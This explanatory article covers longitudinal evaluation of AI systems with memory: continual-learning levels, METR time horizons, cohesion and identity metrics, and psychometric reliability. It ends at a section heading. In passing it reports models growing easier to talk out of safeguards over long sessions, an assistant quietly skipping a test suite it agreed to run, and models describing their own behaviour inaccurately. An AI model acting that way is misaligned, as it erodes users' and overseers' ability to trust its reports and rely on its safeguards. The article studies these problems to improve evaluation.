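# Longitudinal Evaluation of Higher-Order Capability and Cohesion in AI Systems

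## Why one test may not describe a system that keeps running

Longitudinal evaluation of an AI system means measuring the same system repeatedly, in comparable ways, over time as it accumulates experience. Most AI evaluation is instead snapshot evaluation, in which a tester gives a set of tasks to a system in a fresh state and records a score. Readers then treat that score as a description of the system for as long as people use it. Snapshot evaluation suits a system whose behavior stays the same over time, but many systems now in use keep notes, files and records of earlier work, which can change what they do next.

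The difference matters most for higher-order capability and cohesion across time, which a short test barely measures. Higher-order capability is the ability to organise other abilities, for example by planning, monitoring one's own work or learning from errors. Cohesion across time is how well a system's facts, commitments, goals and conduct fit together over days and weeks, allowing for changes that new information justifies.

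### One coding assistant, used for a month

A tester first has to decide what they are testing. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, define a model as a computational construct that draws inferences from inputs to produce outputs. A language model converts input text into output text using weights, which are numbers set by training. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that receives inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects them. People use the system, and it can change while they are using it.

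A developer uses a coding assistant for a month on one software project. On the first morning she asks it to repair a failing test, and it replies with a patch. That input and output make one turn. When she asks a follow-up question, the model receives the earlier exchange along with the new request. A model's context window is the text it can take into account when it produces an output, and a session is a run of turns that share one window. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that supplies instructions, opens files, runs the commands the model requests and returns the results.

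Before the developer closes the program in the evening, the harness saves a few notes to a file: the project indents with tabs, the database tests need a local server, and she likes small commits. This file is a memory store, meaning information outside the weights that later sessions can read. Closing the program clears the context window. When she restarts it the next morning, a new session opens with an empty window, and the harness loads the notes into it but nothing else from the day before.

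By the end of the month, the assistant has stored many notes. Most are still right. The one about the local server is wrong because the project dropped that server in the second week. Another is an instruction to skip the slow test suite, which the developer meant to apply for only one afternoon. Although the weights are the same as on the first morning, the system as a whole has changed.

El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, make a related point about agents, which are systems that take actions through tools over many steps. An evaluation measures the effects of prompt formats, inference settings and execution context as well as the model. For an agent, the input also includes the starting state of its environment, such as its file structure and caches. A failure may come from a broken harness rather than a missing ability. A score therefore applies to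 a model in a particular harness and starting state. If every task begins with an empty memory store, the score describes the assistant only as it is when first used.

The survey *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines an always-on agent as one whose behaviour depends on state accumulated before the current prompt or task. An agent that runs once a day qualifies if it keeps durable state between runs, while one that runs continuously but clears its state between requests does not. State includes task lists, permissions and credentials as well as remembered facts. A cached credential can keep granting access after the user meant it to expire, and a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because the retrieval software ranks it higher.

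### Four cases of adaptation

Pacchiardi and colleagues classify systems by where past experience can change them. They start from a frozen system, which does not adapt, and add three levels of continual learning (CL).

| Case | What changes with use | How long the change lasts | In the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change to last | It treats every request as its first |
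| In-context (CL1) | The contents of the context window | Until the session ends | A correction at turn 5 affects the code at turn 9 |
| Storage-based (CL2) | An external store | Across sessions | Yesterday's notes affect today's code |
| Parameter-based (CL3) | The system's parameters, such as the model's weights | Across sessions | Accepted and rejected suggestions alter the weights |

The levels can combine, and the assistant in the example has the middle two, which are already common in commercial products. Weight changes after deployment remain mostly a research subject. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) described continual learning at scale as some way off for frontier models. It illustrates the risk with an imaginary assistant, CodeBot, whose weights update as users accept or reject its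 suggestions. Users sometimes object when CodeBot refuses a request, and most of those who object have a legitimate purpose. Over thousands of such exchanges, CodeBot learns to refuse less without anyone attacking it, and the refusal test it passed before release no longer describes its behavior.

The two works disagree about whether memory counts as learning. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative separates it from continual learning, arguing that a system that recalls a user's name is only looking it up and its weights don't change. It regards an evaluation of such a system as valid until the next release. Pacchiardi and colleagues count memory as one of the levels of learning. The first position is right when only the model is being tested, and the second when the whole system is. Ding and colleagues point to agents that were designed to learn from experience but, over long horizons, ended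 up performing worse than a baseline with no memory. The distinction still matters for repair, because a user can delete a harmful document from a memory store, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

### When a test result carries over

The argument can be made exact with a little notation from Pacchiardi and colleagues. After turn *t* of session *s*, the system has an internal state z(s,t). The state holds whatever inside the system can influence its next output: previous inputs and outputs, stored memories, weights and other parameters. When an input x arrives, the system draws its output y from a probability distribution

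p(y | z(s,t), x),

that is, the probability of each possible output given the present state and the input. An update rule then produces the next state from the input, the output and any feedback from the environment, such as an error message or a complaint from the user.

Even with the same state z and the same request x, the system may by chance succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so any test needs repeated runs. A change of state, by contrast, alters the distribution of outcomes itself, so the same request may have different odds of success on day 1 and day 20.

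For a frozen system z(s,t) equals z(0,0) at every turn of every session. The state drops out of the expression and the output depends on the input alone. A tester who has sampled enough outputs on enough inputs has then learned something that stays true, at least for inputs like those in the test. (The proviso applies to every benchmark, whether or not the system adapts.)

The same expression also gives a weaker condition. Suppose a test consists of a set of inputs and a grading rule, and the score is the average grade over those inputs and the system's sampled outputs. Call the tested state z₀ and some later state z₁. If p(y | z₀, x) = p(y | z₁, x) for every input x in the test, the expected score is the same in both states, however much they differ otherwise. This condition is stricter than necessary, since the outputs may differ in wording as long as the average grade stays the same. A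 snapshot result therefore carries over if the state stays fixed or changes without affecting the tested behaviour.

Whether a test result carries over depends on which behaviour was tested, as the coding assistant's notes show. A note that the harness saves but never loads has no effect. The note about tabs changes almost every line the assistant writes but probably doesn't affect how many bugs it fixes. For the note about the slow test suite, suppose the fresh assistant runs the full suite before declaring a job finished in 95 tasks out of 100, and in only 40 with the note loaded. A benchmark that counts repaired bugs might give the same score both times, but the old result for how often the assistant checks its work would be badly wrong.

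A tester can sometimes read the notes and see which behaviours they affect, but changes also spread in ways nobody intended. Pacchiardi and colleagues give two examples from training. When one developer rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational style, the model began to mention goblins more often, and fine-tuning on narrow misconduct has produced misconduct in unrelated areas. Both cases involve deliberate training, so they are only analogies for memory stores, and the paper claims only that similar effects are plausible there. The evidence is more direct within a single session, where current language models already lose accuracy in long contexts and become easier to talk out of their safeguards over many turns. A tester who wants to rely on the weaker condition therefore has to check that it holds.

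The full state is too large and too specific to one design to use for comparisons, so Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise it in a behavioural profile, b(s,t), made up of capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do under given conditions). The profile excludes particular facts, such as a memorised access key, and affordances, meaning the tools and permissions available to the system. A system can therefore gain the ability to do more damage while its profile stays stable. If the developer's assistant learns the password to a live customer database in its third week, it may write code as well as before and be just as cautious, but it can now do damage that it couldn't do on its first day.

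### Three sources of change

Over the month the assistant may come to behave differently for three separate reasons.

Material accumulates in the context window during a session. A wrong guess at turn 3 about the cause of a bug is still part of the model's input when it writes its answer at turn 40. Closing the session clears the window.

The store carries selected material from one session to the next, as updated weights would in a system that had them. An error in the notes therefore returns each session until someone removes it. Pacchiardi and colleagues observe that storage-based and parameter-based learning can run separately for each user or centrally for all users. If a team shares a store, the developer's assistant may change because of something a colleague did.

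Finally, the provider may replace or alter the model, independently of anything the assistant has experienced. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes such updates as discrete and controlled. The company gathers feedback, tunes a new version, evaluates it and releases it, but outsiders get little information about how often this happens. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new releases from their account because a release is not a system adapting to its own experience. That boundary is sensible for a theory of learning, but it is harder to draw when measuring a deployed service over several months, because the service may change during that time. If the assistant stops running the tests on day 20, the cause may be an overlong session, a bad note or a new model. Starting a fresh session would fix only the first problem, and deleting the note would fix only the second.

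The project also changes during the month. Under the definitions above, the code is part of the environment, not the system, so a falling success rate may mean only that the remaining bugs are harder. But the assistant wrote some of that code, so the system and its environment are not fully separate. Because the assistant's outputs shape its later inputs, two copies of the same release that start with different users will diverge, and a full evaluation would have to sample many possible histories.

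### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how AI agents cope with long work is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and the measure's name is easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It then fits a logistic curve to the agent's results, with success becoming less likely as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

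An agent built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model that METR added to its chart in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the original plot had the horizon doubling every four months, and that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer and finds some capabilities still improving exponentially. The growth rate looks more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty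 in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The kind of task also matters. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful.

According to METR, a horizon of 16 hours expresses the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The figure also does not show that a deployed system stays reliable for 16 hours, or for a month. METR's standard procedure runs each task six times independently, so one run has no influence on the next. This gives a careful snapshot of the early state described above, repeated to average out chance. The doubling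 trend spans time, but it compares successive models rather than following one system as it ages.

METR's time horizon also, by design, does not cover a month of short, linked jobs with the coding assistant. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them side by side. The developer's month consists largely of jobs that last about an hour, but they share a code base and a memory store, and the notes from one job are loaded into the next, which may well help. METR compares its test conditions to those of a new hire or freelancer who knows little about the project. An assistant with a month of accurate notes is better placed than that, but one with a month of stale notes may be worse placed, and the time horizon does not indicate which to expect.

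## What higher-order capability and cohesion mean in a test

Most agent benchmarks, including the tasks behind METR's time horizon, record whether the agent finished the job. An agent that fails a long job because it planned badly gets the same score as one that fails because it never noticed a step had gone wrong. To test abilities like planning and noticing errors separately and over time, a tester has to decide beforehand what to observe on each occasion and which differences between occasions count as failures.

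### Four abilities, each observed at two times

In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) propose scoring an agent from 0 to 1 on each of five criteria, based on its whole run through a task, including every model call, tool call and result. Temporal continuity covers how the agent uses its memory, and adaptive interaction covers how it revises its strategy after feedback. Metacognitive monitoring covers whether it tracks its own reasoning and changes course when that reasoning looks unreliable. The other two criteria cover how sensitive the agent is to context and how it combines information from different tools or media.

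Each criterion comes with a perturbation, a deliberate change to the task that shows whether the system has the ability. To test adaptive interaction, for example, a tester plants different kinds of error in a tool's output. If the agent responds to every error by retrying the same call, it is not adapting.

These criteria apply to a single run, but the same approach works over a longer period. The table shows how it applies to the coding assistant a developer uses for a month.

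| Ability | Early observation | Later observation | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The assistant writes a six-step plan for moving the project to a new database | After step 2 and a restart, it learns that a library needed for step 4 is no longer available | It attempts step 4 unchanged, or abandons steps that the news does not affect |
| Self-monitoring | It estimates its chance of success on 50 tasks, some of them impossible, and then attempts them | It does the same with 50 comparable tasks in week 4 | Its estimates no longer match its success rate, or it submits work that it has itself rated as doubtful |
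| Learning from feedback | The developer corrects the way it handles dates | A different file raises the same problem | It repeats the mistake, or applies the correction where it does not belong |
| Maintaining commitments | It agrees to run the full test suite before it declares a job finished | It finishes another job three weeks later, with no reminder | It skips the suite although nobody has released it from the agreement |

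A failure counts against the higher-order ability only if the assistant can do the parts. If it cannot write the code for step 4 even when that is the whole task, the weakness is in coding, not planning, so a tester should also give it each step as a separate task.

Measuring learning from feedback also requires a comparison, because the assistant might have handled the second file correctly without the correction. The tester can restore a copy of the assistant from just before the correction and give the second file to both versions. If the corrected version succeeds in 18 runs out of 20 and the uncorrected one in 11, the correction raised the success rate by about 35 percentage points. Upreti and colleagues limit adaptive interaction to changes within one session. If the assistant has a memory store, the tester should repeat the comparison after a restart, because the assistant may follow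 a correction during a session but fail to retain it.

Self-monitoring involves both judging one's own reliability and acting on that judgment. Upreti and colleagues cite MIRROR, an earlier evaluation of sixteen models from eight laboratories, as evidence that models may have usable signals about their own reliability and still fail to act on them. A tester who records only the assistant's stated confidence would miss this failure. The tester also has to record whether the assistant checked its work, asked for help or carried on when its confidence was low.

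Upreti and colleagues predict that agents with equal overall scores will have different profiles, and that these differences will predict how each agent fails in use. They leave the benchmark that could test this to future work.

### Keeping a claim until something bears on it

Upreti and colleagues define temporal continuity to mean that a system that asserts p at one time should still assert it later unless new information changes the matter. Without that exception, a test could simply ask the same question twice and compare the answers, and a system that never changes its answers could pass. For example, the project dropped the local server in week 2, so if the coding assistant still tells the developer in week 4 that the database tests need it, the answer is consistent with earlier ones but wrong.

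A test of cohesion therefore needs two rates. Let r be how often the system keeps p when nothing relevant has changed, and u how often it gives up p after receiving information that defeats it. The two can be combined as r + u − 1, which is 1 only when both rates are 1. It is 0 for a system that always repeats itself (r = 1, u = 0) and for one that abandons every claim as soon as anyone raises the subject again (r = 0, u = 1), whereas a simple average would give each of them 0.5. With r = 0.9 and u = 0.6, the combined score is 0.5. The separate rates are still worth reporting, because a system that changes its answers without reason needs a different repair from one that fails to update on new information.

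The tester also has to decide beforehand which messages count as evidence about p. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) describes a model that correctly states that vaccines do not cause autism. Three turns later the user says, without evidence, that they think vaccines do, and the model concedes that there are debates. The user's belief is not evidence about vaccines, so the concession lowers r. But if the developer mentions that the team dropped the server last week, her word is excellent evidence about her own project, and the assistant should revise.

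Natangelo adds that a system should make its revisions explicit and give reasons for them. A system that contradicts an earlier answer without acknowledging the change would then fail, even if the later answer is right. This rule is sensible for commitments, since other people plan around them, but it seems excessive for every small fact. Commitments also have a scope. When the developer told the assistant to skip the slow tests, she meant for one afternoon, so an assistant that still skips them in week 4 is not keeping a commitment.

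Memory tests should also check both that a system recalls relevant history and that it leaves irrelevant history alone. In another of Natangelo's examples, a system should recall a user's food allergy when the talk turns to meal planning. Tests that plant a fact and then ask for it measure only recall. *RealCompanion* (2026) instead uses conversations that ten people had with a companion app over periods of 36 to 120 days. In a random sample of their messages, only 3.4% required anything from outside the recent thread, and for those the furthest item needed was a median of 2,157 messages back. When the models saw only a message that called for no history, they never brought up a missing past. When the researchers added ten earlier messages chosen without regard to the new one, the models drew on the past 60.8% of the time. A system that always searches its memory could therefore do well on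 a planted-fact test but annoy users by bringing up irrelevant history.

### Three definitions of staying the same

Upreti and colleagues' temporal continuity is the narrowest of three published definitions. It covers whether what an agent asserts and undertakes during a run is internally consistent. Testers measure how recall falls as the distance from the original statement grows, and check whether the agent notices contradictions without prompting. The perturbations include planting facts that conflict with later inputs and extending a session beyond the context window. An agent can score low even when its memory store holds the right facts, because it may fail to reconcile them with new ones.

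Natangelo asks more broadly whether someone who returns to a system after a gap is dealing with the same interlocutor. The answer depends on five axes: memory for important facts, persistence of goals, self-correction, stability of style and opinions, and continuity of role. A medical example shows how they interact. A system has stored that its user has favism, an inherited condition that makes certain drugs dangerous. It suggests aspirin and, when the user objects, suggests an antibiotic that carries the same warning. Neither the stored fact nor the user's correction affected the second recommendation. Natangelo deliberately sets no protocols or thresholds, so two testers could accept the framework and still disagree about whether a system passes.

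Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, supply the missing formulas. They define an agent's identity as the set of its attributes that stay within a chosen tolerance at all the times under study. The tester has to pick the attributes first, since almost any system will have something about it that stays the same. Their metrics are:

- identifiability, the share of repeated start-ups in which the agent gives a matching account of who it is;
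- continuity, the share of questions about earlier steps that it answers correctly, such as an ID number it received at step 1;
- consistency, the share of paired rewordings of a question that get compatible answers;
- persistence, the similarity of its self-summaries from one session to the next;
- recovery, how far it returns to its original state after a disturbance and a correction.

A tester can apply the recovery formula to conduct. The formula divides the distance from the original state after correction by the distance before correction, then subtracts the result from 1. Suppose the assistant runs the full test suite in 95 jobs out of 100 at first, in 40 after a bad note enters its memory, and in 84 once the developer corrects it. The gap shrinks from 55 to 11, so recovery is 1 − 11/55, or 0.8.

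The frameworks differ most in how they treat justified change. Upreti and colleagues exempt it in their definition, and Natangelo accepts a revision if the system announces and explains it. Perrier and Bennett allow in principle that an agent can keep its identity while particular attributes change, but their persistence formula doesn't account for whether a change is justified.

### A persistence score worked through

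To calculate persistence, a tester starts the agent in D sessions and asks each time for a summary of who it is and what it is trying to do. Call the summary from session t F(t), and let d be a measure of the distance between two summaries, such as the difference in meaning that a language model's numerical representations of them imply. The score is

P = 1/(D − 1) × Σ max(0, 1 − d(F(t), F(t+1)) / (M + ε)),

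where the sum runs over the D − 1 pairs of neighbouring sessions, M is the largest distance between any two summaries in the whole set, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the developer collects a summary on each of four successive Mondays. The distances between consecutive summaries are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40, and the largest distance, between the first and last summaries, is 0.50. Ignoring ε, the three terms are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, so their average, P, is 0.6.

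Because the distances are divided by M, P would still be 0.6 if every distance were ten times smaller and the summaries differed only in a word here and there. Scores from two systems are therefore hard to compare unless the tester also reports M. Steady drift gives a high score. If the summaries move the same distance in the same direction every day for 31 days, each step is one thirtieth of the total and P is about 0.97, although the last summary may have little in common with the first. An agent that alternates between two almost identical wordings scores close to zero, because every step is as large as the largest distance in the set. A plot of each summary's distance from the first would show the drift. Perrier and Bennett use a similar measure elsewhere in the paper and find that agents' descriptions of themselves move away from the initial prompt as a conversation gets longer.

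A better distance measure would not solve the more basic problem that P compares only what the agent writes about itself. Suppose the harness loads the same sentence into every session, describing a careful engineer who always runs the full test suite, and the assistant repeats it word for word whenever the tester asks for a summary. All the distances are then zero, so P is 1. Over the same month, the share of jobs in which the assistant runs the suite could fall from 95% to 40% without changing P.

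### How well self-descriptions match conduct

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, measured how far this problem extends in practice. Earlier researchers had found that language models' answers to personality questionnaires predict their behaviour poorly, but those questionnaires were written for people, and human traits may not fit language models. Contreras wrote 300 items about behaviour typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, and put each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers sorted into five factors: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts. Language models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a subset of 300.

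The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal standards, and the models' scores hardly varied between runs, but the mean correlation between self-description and human ratings was only 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). People and the judge models agreed much better, at 0.51, so there were real differences in behaviour to detect. The correlation between self-description and human ratings was higher for verbosity, at 0.40, though with only 25 models its interval also included zero. It was −0.14 for guardedness, the trait that people rated most reliably. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

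Judge models may not be a safe substitute for human raters. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. A tester who used only judge models to check the self-reports would have concluded that the self-reports were valid.

Contreras compared different models with one another, but a questionnaire that ranks models badly might still detect a change in one of them. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It gave a 44-item human personality questionnaire to 100 personas, which are characters that a model plays on instruction, before and after 11 imagined life events. The changes in their answers were repeatable across eight models, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.71 between immediate and delayed changes. But a repeatable change in answers may only be a change in how the system fills in questionnaires. The paper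 treats whether the changes show up in concrete decisions as a separate dimension, which needs its own measurement.

Self-report is more accurate for identifying which character a model is playing. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026), the self-reports of 75 personas correlated at 0.62 on average with outside annotations of the characters' traits. Profiles based on the models' behaviour correlated slightly less, at 0.57 and 0.52. This is consistent with Contreras's result because the annotations describe the character, and a model instructed to play that character can report its traits accurately whether or not it later behaves that way.

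Evidence from long interactions comes mainly from AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or emotional support. *Best Friends, Not Forever* (Venkit, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) introduced ANCHOR, an audit with 2,008 synthetic conversations across 27 personas, nine interaction schedules, three memory settings and four models. One part tests whether the companion keeps its assigned role, boundaries, values and style, using a 102-item questionnaire and judgements of individual turns. The other uses 110 multiple-choice questions to test the companion's grasp of the history it shares with the user.

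No model, in any configuration, reliably preserved either the persona or the history. Accuracy on the history questions averaged 44.4%, and recall of the user's own state stayed near 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. No memory setting consistently fixed these failures. The questionnaire results also did not match the judgements of individual turns. This mismatch alone does not establish which measure was wrong, because the questionnaire results changed with the choice of evaluator, but Contreras's human ratings give some reason to distrust the questionnaire first. Venkit and colleagues advise against combining such results into a single trust or stability score.

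An agent can also behave well after its self-description has changed. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studied persistent agents after removing the standing instruction that defined their persona. Agents that had just had a persona-rich conversation with a person kept their identity in all 20 sessions. When they had instead had a single automatic check-in, some failure followed in all 10 sessions. An agent could later return to behaving like the persona without recovering its identity, so a tester who looked only at conduct would have recorded a full recovery. That may not matter much for a coding assistant, but it might matter a great deal to the user of an AI companion.

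### Whether capability depends on identity

Perrier and Bennett argue that an agent's reasoning, planning and action depend on a stable identity, so the agent gets worse at its work as that identity erodes. Natangelo treats continuity as one joint property that requires all five axes, none of which is enough alone. The supporting analogy is a patient with dissociative identity disorder, who may do well on separate tests of memory and self-control, though no clinician would conclude from those scores that the patient's identity was intact.

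*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of work up to August 2026, divides persistence into conversation context, episodic memory (a record of past events), a task record that lets work resume, a learned skill, and durable authority (permissions that last). None of these can replace another. After a restart, the coding assistant may find its task list but no record of why it rejected an earlier design, and its server password may still work a week after the job that needed it ended. Fluency is not evidence of which of these has survived. In *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), nine people spent a month with a companion system that could not accumulate memories and never told them so.

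The available experiments mostly support keeping the measurements separate. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) followed models playing assigned characters through long dialogues. The models' knowledge of the character, use of its style and consistency in the role all declined, but their accuracy on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, mostly showed no significant change. In dialogues with a practical goal, the quality of general answers eventually fell, but it also fell for the same models with no persona, so loss of persona cannot be the whole explanation. In *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of persona drift in long coding sessions, a short exchange that included an identity reminder improved compliance with unfamiliar output formats no more than a placebo without persona content.

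These results count against the idea that a system needs a stable character to stay competent. They are weaker evidence against Perrier and Bennett, who include an agent's goals and current plan in its identity. An agent that forgets its goal will pursue it badly, but if identity includes goals, the link between identity and capability is partly true by definition. The failure could be explained just as well by measuring goal persistence directly.

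A correlation between identity scores and planning scores would not show that one affects the other. If an agent loses part of its memory, both its self-description and its plans may get worse. A better experiment would change only the self-description, keep the task record, memory and context length the same, and then measure planning.

Natangelo's argument does expose a weakness in separate scores. Suppose the assistant recalls the relevant facts in 90% of jobs, keeps to its goal in 90% and applies earlier corrections in 90%. The share of jobs free of all three faults could be anywhere from 70%, if the faults never coincide, to 90%, if they always occur in the same jobs. The three averages are identical in both cases, so a tester should score all the abilities on the same jobs and report how often they succeed together. The developer still needs the separate rates to decide whether to clean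 up the notes or rewrite the plan. Persona should be reported separately where users depend on it, as they do with a companion, but a coding assistant's report can often leave it out.

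## Separating real change from noise and altered services

Suppose the coding assistant repairs 70% of a set of bugs on day 1 and 67% on day 30. A month of bad notes could explain the fall, but so could chance, harder bugs, a stricter grader or a change the provider made to the service. A tester usually can't tell these explanations apart once the month is over, so the test has to allow for them from the start.

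### Keeping the test the same

A checkpoint is a scheduled point at which the tester measures the system. The newsletter article *Version Drift* recommends using two kinds of item at each checkpoint: an anchor set, whose items and scoring rules never change, and a challenge set of new items. The tester uses the anchors to compare results over time, and the new items to check whether the system is doing well only because it remembers the anchors. If a coding assistant's score rises by eight points on the anchors but not on new bugs of the same kind, it has probably memorized the anchors. This check works only if the new bugs are as hard as the old ones, which a tester can arrange by collecting one large pool of bugs at the start and assigning them to checkpoints at random.

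A tester can also reword the anchors. Psychologists use parallel forms, which are differently worded versions of a test that measure the same thing, because people remember questions. But language models can react to changes that a person would barely notice. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes an experiment in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. If the assistant got one form on day 1 and the other on day 30, an effect like this would look like drift. To avoid this, the tester can give half the items in each form at the first checkpoint and swap the forms at the second, so that a constant difference between the forms cancels out.

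A score can also change because the model version changed. A provider may offer a model under an alias, which always points to the newest release, or as a dated snapshot. *Version Drift* notes that Google moves its "latest" aliases when a new release comes out, while OpenAI provides dated snapshots. Testing a snapshot, which developers call pinning the version, rules out this explanation. Answers can still vary between runs, so each item still needs several runs. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers to record the provider, version, query date and settings, and to archive the exact prompts and raw outputs. A tester who doubts the grader can then shuffle the archived day-1 and day-30 answers and have one grader mark them all without knowing the dates.

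Human graders may become stricter over time, even when the models they grade haven't changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and either pick the better one or mark both as bad. They kept only pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and the mean share was 17.1%. Within the same voter, the share rose by 1.90 points a month, though the study identified voters by network address, which several people may share. In contrast, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024.

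The voting log contains no prompt text, so the study could adjust for harder questions only through tags such as language and difficulty. Harder questions that the tags miss may explain part of the trend, although the trend also appeared on easy English prompts. Either way, a tester who asked people on two dates whether the assistant's answers were acceptable might have recorded a decline even though the system had not changed.

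Chen and colleagues also corrected each model's trend using the monthly change estimated from other models' pairs alone, which shrank the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A tester can make a similar correction by giving every test to both the assistant and a reference system, such as an open-weight model that runs on the tester's own machine with a fixed harness and an empty memory store. If the assistant's score falls by five points and the reference's by four, the test or the grading has probably changed, and the assistant's own decline is nearer one point. This estimate has a wider margin of error than the raw fall because it includes the chance error of both systems.

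### Testing a copy

Every input, including a test item, can change the state z(s,t). Suppose the tester gives the developer's assistant 500 bugs on day 10. The harness may save notes about them, so that the assistant already has some of the answers on day 30. These notes may also crowd out the developer's own notes when the harness searches the store. The day-30 score would then measure an assistant that the earlier test had changed.

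The tester should therefore copy the state, test the copy and discard it while the original carries on working. For a system with stored memory, the copy needs to include the memory store, the harness settings and, in the middle of a session, the context window. If the system learns by changing its weights, the copy needs to include those too. Each run of each item should start from a fresh copy, or the answer to item 1 becomes part of the state for item 2. The copy also needs a separate environment, with a duplicate of the code and dummy credentials. Otherwise, it could alter the project the original is working on or write to a store they share.

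A tester can copy an AI system at each checkpoint and test only the copy, so the original keeps no memory of the test. The tester can then reuse the same items at every checkpoint, which makes comparisons far more precise. Psychologists can't do this with people, who remember earlier tests. However, an outside tester often can't copy state stored on a provider's servers. One substitute is to open several accounts at the start, give them identical histories and test each account only once, although accounts with the same inputs can still diverge by chance. Items sent through a provider's service may also end up in a later model's training data, which copying doesn't prevent.

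### What a reliability coefficient measures

Lin defines test–retest reliability as the stability of scores when a researcher gives the same test to the same entity on separate occasions. The usual measure is the retest correlation,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²),

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the scores of system i at the two checkpoints, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. (For a single system, i can stand for an item instead.) Suppose five assistants score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on day 1, and 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on day 30. The correlation is a perfect 1, although every assistant has lost ten points.

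The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between the systems. Let B be the variance between systems, W the variance between checkpoints and E the variance left over. Two versions are common:

- consistency, B / (B + E), which researchers label ICC(3,1) when it applies to single scores;
- absolute agreement, B / (B + W + E), or ICC(2,1).

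In the example, B is 250, W is 50 and E is 0, so consistency is 1 and agreement is 0.83. A tester looking for drift should use the agreement version and report the average change beside it. All these coefficients also depend on how widely scores vary within the group. If the five assistants had scored within a point of one another, chance alone could have changed their ranking and brought r close to zero, even if none of the assistants had changed.

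The time between tests matters as much as the choice of coefficient. If a tester runs the same item twice, minutes apart, on identical copies, both answers normally come from the same distribution p(y | z, x). The difference between them measures sampling variation, which the tester needs to know. But the notes, the service and the graders have had no time to change, so a high coefficient from such runs is not evidence of stability over months.

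Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires, five times in Chinese and five times in English. They describe the retest correlations and ICC(3,1) values as high for most models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini were among the most consistent, and Kimi-K2 was less so. Classifiers trained on all but one run identified which model had given the answers in the remaining run with 81% to 83% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing.

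These runs took place between 10 and 17 April 2026, and each item was a separate request with no memory of the others. The results show that a fresh model's answers are repeatable within about a week. Shao and colleagues tested the models again in late June with a different prompt, and they acknowledge that the differences may reflect changes in the services as well as the wording. Rerunning the April prompt in June would have separated these two effects. Their retry rule also hid some variation, because when a model refused or gave an unusable answer, the software asked up to four more times and kept the first valid reply.

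In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, with five runs each. They measured reliability as the share of answers that stayed the same when they altered the test, rather than as stability over time. Reliability was acceptable under small rewordings but dropped significantly when they reversed the order of the answer options, and Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B were particularly inconsistent. Models with more sexist or racist questionnaire scores tended, if anything, to show less bias when they wrote reference letters or recommended neighbourhoods. As with Contreras's questionnaire, even a very repeatable score may not measure the behaviour a tester cares about.

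### How many items a comparison needs

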